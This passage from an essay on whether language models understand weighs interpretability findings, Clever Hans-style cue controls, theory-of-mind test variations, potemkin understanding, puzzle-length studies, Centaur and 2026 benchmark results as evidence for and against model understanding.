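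The same paper tested networks trained on Othello. After further training, they tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that the network can sometimes choose moves before it has worked out the whole board. The network had learned the board mainly to find legal moves, so differences that didn't affect those moves mattered less.

### One skull, two networks

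Two networks can give identical outputs and still differ greatly inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), for example, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the others to draw the same pictures using gradient descent.

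The networks produced pictures that looked the same but responded very differently when the researchers changed their weights. In the network from Picbreeder, changing one weight could open and close the skull's mouth, and changing another could make it wink. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that had little to do with its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation "fractured", because it splits up what belongs together, and "entangled", because it mixes what should be separate.

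Two networks can draw identical pictures of a symmetrical face in different ways. Let *x* be a point's horizontal position, measured from the picture's centre and negative on the left. One network first computes |*x*|, the distance from the centre, which is the same for 3 and −3, so it can draw both eyes with the same units. The other network draws each eye separately. It has in effect learned the same fact twice, so moving the eyes further apart takes two changes in this network but only one in the first.

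These networks are tiny, and each had only one picture to learn, so training put little pressure on them to find a more efficient organisation. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that fracture also occurs in large models. Gradient descent does not always produce fracture, since the network that learned to add on a circle is a counterexample.

One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues tests something close to this in a large model. If a model's knowledge of France were fractured, questions about the country's capital, language and continent might each rely on a different internal state. The researchers replaced the single state for "France" with the one for "China", and all three answers changed to the right ones for China. They repeated this with other countries and with months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question for each. The model's top answer was the expected one in 76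 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

The results were most reliable for countries, so the model's knowledge of them seems to be at least partly unified. The results for number words were poor, and the researchers suggest that the model may do its calculations with small numbers elsewhere, or that the lens may have picked out the wrong states for them. The poor results would be evidence about how the model organises its knowledge only if the first explanation is right.

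## What successes and failures on tests show

Few people can test a model by replacing its internal state for "France" with the one for "China". Most have to ask it questions and judge the answers, and a model can answer correctly for reasons other than the ability being tested.

The standard example is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a retired teacher, showed to crowds in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans could apparently add, read and tell the time, tapping out each answer with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves, and Hans nearly always got them wrong. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up, without meaning to, when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw them move.

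Hans had a real ability to notice movements that hardly anyone else had noticed, but he wasn't doing arithmetic. He would have answered another thousand of von Osten's sums correctly, but Pfungst learned more from a few questions because he had removed the cue.

A language model's cues are in its text, so the controls are different. Researchers write unseen items, which the model can't have memorised. They also reword familiar items slightly so that the right answer changes, and test for transfer by setting a different kind of task that requires the same ability. Unseen items alone are not enough, because a shortcut can work on new questions too, as relying on the word "not" did for BERT.

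### Stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief stories, such as one in which an object is moved while someone is away. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 new stories of this kind, written by an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski argued that either such models have a theory of mind or the tests don't measure it.

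Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the stories. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly gave the word "chocolate" a 99% probability as what Sam believes is in the bag. It still gave "chocolate" 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark himself thinks the cat is still in the basket.

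Ullman uses the analogy of a machine that answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be wrong to average the results and report 99% success at multiplication, because a general method would also work on larger numbers. So he thinks such failures should outweigh a high average score.

His argument assumes that the alterations wouldn't make the stories harder for anyone with a theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed half of them. People have a theory of mind, so a model's failure on one of these stories can't by itself show that the model lacks a theory of mind.

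#### Why the models failed

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) looked for the step at which models went wrong. They used 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels, and asked for each answer 20 times. GPT-4 was right about 20% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so something was biasing the model towards the label.

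Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container after reading the label raised the score to 40%, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. When the added sentence said instead that she recognised what the label said, the score was only 27%, which suggests that the extra sentence did not help just by separating the label from the question.

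GPT-4 could therefore use information about what the character knew, but it often failed to infer that someone who looks at something usually recognises it. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns but had a less robust theory of mind than people have. That seems right, though the inference it missed is arguably part of theory of mind. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the same help.

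Strachan and colleagues found a failure with a different cause: GPT-4 had made the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that her curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't include this information. When asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, it answered correctly every time.

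LLaMA2-70B was otherwise the weakest of the models compared, but it beat people on the original version of this test, in which the right answer is always that the speaker didn't know. When the researchers wrote new stories in which the speaker probably did know, the model's apparent advantage disappeared. Its earlier success may therefore have come from a habit of answering "no". GPT-4, by contrast, had an ability that its failures didn't show.

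#### Newer models

Those models are all old now. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which all write out their reasoning before they answer. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case the models had trained on his. The last column of the table shows the four models' average score, with partial credit for nearly correct reasoning.

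| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the right belief (Ullman) | Average score of four newer models, from 0 to 1 (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled container is transparent | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| The character can't read the label | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| A trusted friend has told her what is inside | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| She filled and labelled the container herself | 0.10 | 0.88 |
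| Someone moves an object between transparent containers | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Someone moves an object from on top of one container to on top of another | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The newer models handled most of the changes but failed on two. In one of those stories, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Adu should see the flower when he returns, but in its working Claude classified the story as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest.

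De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two stories are hard for models because a person solves them by picturing the scene. But the same models did well when a labelled container was transparent, so they can't simply lack the idea that people can see through transparent things. Claude's working fits the simpler explanation that it recognised a familiar kind of story and gave the familiar answer. Ullman suspected something similar of GPT-3.5, though it now happens in far fewer cases.

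On the other five changes, Claude averaged 1.0 with its written reasoning switched on and 0.7 with it off. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning helps a model use an existing ability more reliably, rather than giving it a new one. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than similar models without the extra training. On one test, DeepSeek-R1 did much better when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. It had apparently been comparing the options with the story instead of working out the answer, so the test's format had caused some of its failures.

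New stories don't completely solve the problem of memorisation either, because a model can still draw on research about similar questions. In a study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5 to predict how people would answer a new false-belief question with four containers. Depending on the setting, 46–62% of its written reasoning cited research findings, such as that 80–90% of people choose the original container. Those findings mostly came from simpler tests with two containers. GPT-5 predicted that 80–85% of people would choose the original container, but only 59–71% had.

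A model's success is harder to explain by familiarity with a test when it carries over to a different kind of task. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes tasks in which a model had to plan actions that would lead other characters to hold particular beliefs, without talking them into it. GPT-5 completed about 80% of these tasks, more than the human participants did, although changes of context affected it more than them. Its failures on ordinary questions about beliefs didn't predict where it would fail on the planning tasks. We would expect a person who can't say what Sam believes to have trouble changing Sam's beliefs. This may not hold for a language model, so its failure on one test is weaker evidence about its other abilities than a person's would be.

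Harder tests can still reveal weaknesses. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that are difficult for models. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly above chance on these stories. But such a search will find failures if a model has any weakness, so the result doesn't show how common failures are in ordinary stories.

### Defining a concept and using it

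Exams work for people partly because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to expose it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put this idea in mathematical form. Let *c* be the correct interpretation of a concept and *f* any interpretation that a person might actually have. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if, for every such *f*:

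*f* agrees with *c* on every question in *S* → *f* agrees with *c* on every question

A keystone is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept being tested. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, so it could answer every question in the set correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this "potemkin understanding", after fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

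Researchers tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, their failure rate was 0.55 when recognising examples, and 0.40 when producing or editing them.

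The figure of 0.55 is double the models' error rate at recognising examples, which was about 28%. This was a yes-or-no task, so the researchers doubled the rate to make 1 stand for guessing. The other two figures are ordinary error rates.

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said, when asked, that it didn't rhyme. This combination is odd, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to a comparison group of people. They relied on examples of errors that they thought a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. People can also give a correct definition without understanding the concept. Many students, for example, can recite a definition of the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something only because of what one has already spent on it) but fail to recognise it in a story.

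The researchers partly answered this objection by requiring models to answer several examples correctly as well as give a correct definition. Models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on further questions. This result is better evidence of a gap between success on a few questions and general competence, though it doesn't show how large the gap would be in people.

They also had each model judge its own examples. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03. Such contradictions are therefore avoidable in language models. However, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models had to write related questions, answer them and mark the answers. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or earlier, so its failure rates can't be applied to current models.

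### Puzzles that keep getting longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes:

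2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 31 moves with five discs, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with fifteen. "The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on this and similar puzzles. The models did well on short puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles got longer. As they neared that point, they also began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

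Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the scoring was to blame. The models had to write out every move, and the longest solutions exceeded their output limits. At ten tokens a move, a fifteen-disc solution would take more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, several models succeeded. He also pointed out that the study's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three had no solution, and that the study had counted them as failures by the models.

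The scoring also counts a small mistake as a complete failure, as exact-answer scoring did in the tests of emergent abilities. A model with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each move right would have a 97% chance of solving the puzzle with five discs and a 36% chance with ten, and it would almost certainly fail with fifteen. A person could easily make a mistake too when writing out a thousand moves by hand, and that wouldn't show that she didn't understand the puzzle.

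But these objections don't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs when they solved it in stages, so output limits weren't the only cause. But on river crossings that did have solutions, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The study found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, but not a general limit on reasoning. These tests used models from 2025, so they don't show where newer ones would fail.

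### A model that was told to choose A

Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama model that researchers trained further on data from psychology experiments to predict people's choices. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, its makers reported in *Nature* in July 2025 that it reproduced human responses in 160 tasks. They also said that it predicted choices in modified experiments that weren't in its training data.

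Researchers at Zhejiang University then replaced the questions with the instruction "Please choose answer A". A system that understood the instruction would have chosen A every time, but Centaur kept giving the answers from the original data. The researchers concluded that it had learned statistical patterns in the data and didn't interpret the questions.

This is the closest parallel to Hans, because the researchers removed what was supposed to guide the answers and the answers hardly changed. Centaur might instead have been using patterns in the choices themselves, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice that was just rewarded. It passed a test with new items but failed one with altered instructions.

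The result is a serious problem for the claim that Centaur simulates human thought, but it is much weaker evidence about language models in general. Most chatbots would easily follow the instruction to choose A, whereas Centaur's extra training rewarded it for predicting what people had chosen in experiments, not for doing what it was told.

### Successes in late 2026

Recent successes are much harder to dismiss than those of 2023. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

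In September, the foundation published two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to a game and manages what it sees of its earlier moves. The lower score is from a standard harness that is the same for all companies' models, so it is the one to compare with 30.2%. The higher score is from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

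In the question "Does S understand T?", S is a different system for each score. The model with the standard harness often failed to solve the games, while the model with OpenAI's harness almost always succeeded. One possible explanation is that Astra could usually work out the rules but lost track of what it had learned. People use notebooks to avoid the same problem, and they still have to solve the puzzle themselves. Even so, the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had general intelligence.

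FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had corrected it in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch has also disclosed that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, which makes it harder to rule out that OpenAI's models benefited. The test marks only final answers, so a model can sometimes get the right one without a proof.

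Proofs are better evidence. Keller and Eisenmann note that models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems were new. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors.

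A checked proof rules out a lucky answer because it shows that the conclusion follows, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim. The unchecked manuscripts are only claims until specialists have read them. As with AlphaEvolve's improvements, the model can't have copied a new proof whole from people, though it may have combined known methods, as human mathematicians often do.

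### What would change anyone's mind

Developers train models heavily on mathematics and programming, and critics sometimes attribute the resulting success merely to practice. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) compares this practice to coaching people for an IQ test, which raises their scores but makes those scores worse predictors of how they will do on other tasks. The same can happen to models, because developers have strong incentives to improve results on well-known tests.

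But medical students also practise for years, and nobody thinks this shows that they don't understand medicine. The important thing is how far the ability extends beyond the practice. A model trained on thousands of stories about transparent bags might pass every new story of that kind and still fail when the bag was open. If it could also handle windows, mirrors and people who are looking the other way, it would understand sight, at least on an ability-based account, and it would be hard to say what further understanding it lacked.

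The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, a surprising success or failure tells us less about a model than it would about a person. A failure is most informative when it recurs across many items, people given the same items succeed, and small changes show where the process goes wrong. Pi and colleagues' experiment meets the first and third conditions but not the second.

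It would also help if both sides said in advance what results would change their minds. Kosinski committed himself to accepting the standard tests, which made his claim easy to challenge by altering them. Marcus wrote after GPT-5's release that he had anticipated its problems two weeks earlier. That was a real prediction, since the problems might not have appeared. But predicting that a new model will make some mistakes is fairly safe, and it doesn't establish which successes would count as evidence of understanding.

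Ullman acknowledged in 2023 that later models might well pass his altered stories, and wrote that one could still deny that they had a theory of mind. He argued that people judge minds partly by the processes behind the behaviour, and that a model might pass because it had seen enough examples to cover the range of possible stories. He set this standard in advance, but it means that no test score could prove him wrong.

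Evidence about how a model reaches its answers could show that it keeps track of what people believe. Ullman believes that machines can in principle have any human mental ability, so he has no general reason to reject such evidence. Suppose a model reads a story in which Sam is wrong about what is in a bag. Researchers could look for an internal state that represents what Sam believes is in the bag, separate from the state that represents what is really there. If changing only the first state changed the model's predictions about what Sam would say and do, but not its description of the bag, and this held across many different stories, the model would be keeping track of Sam's beliefs.
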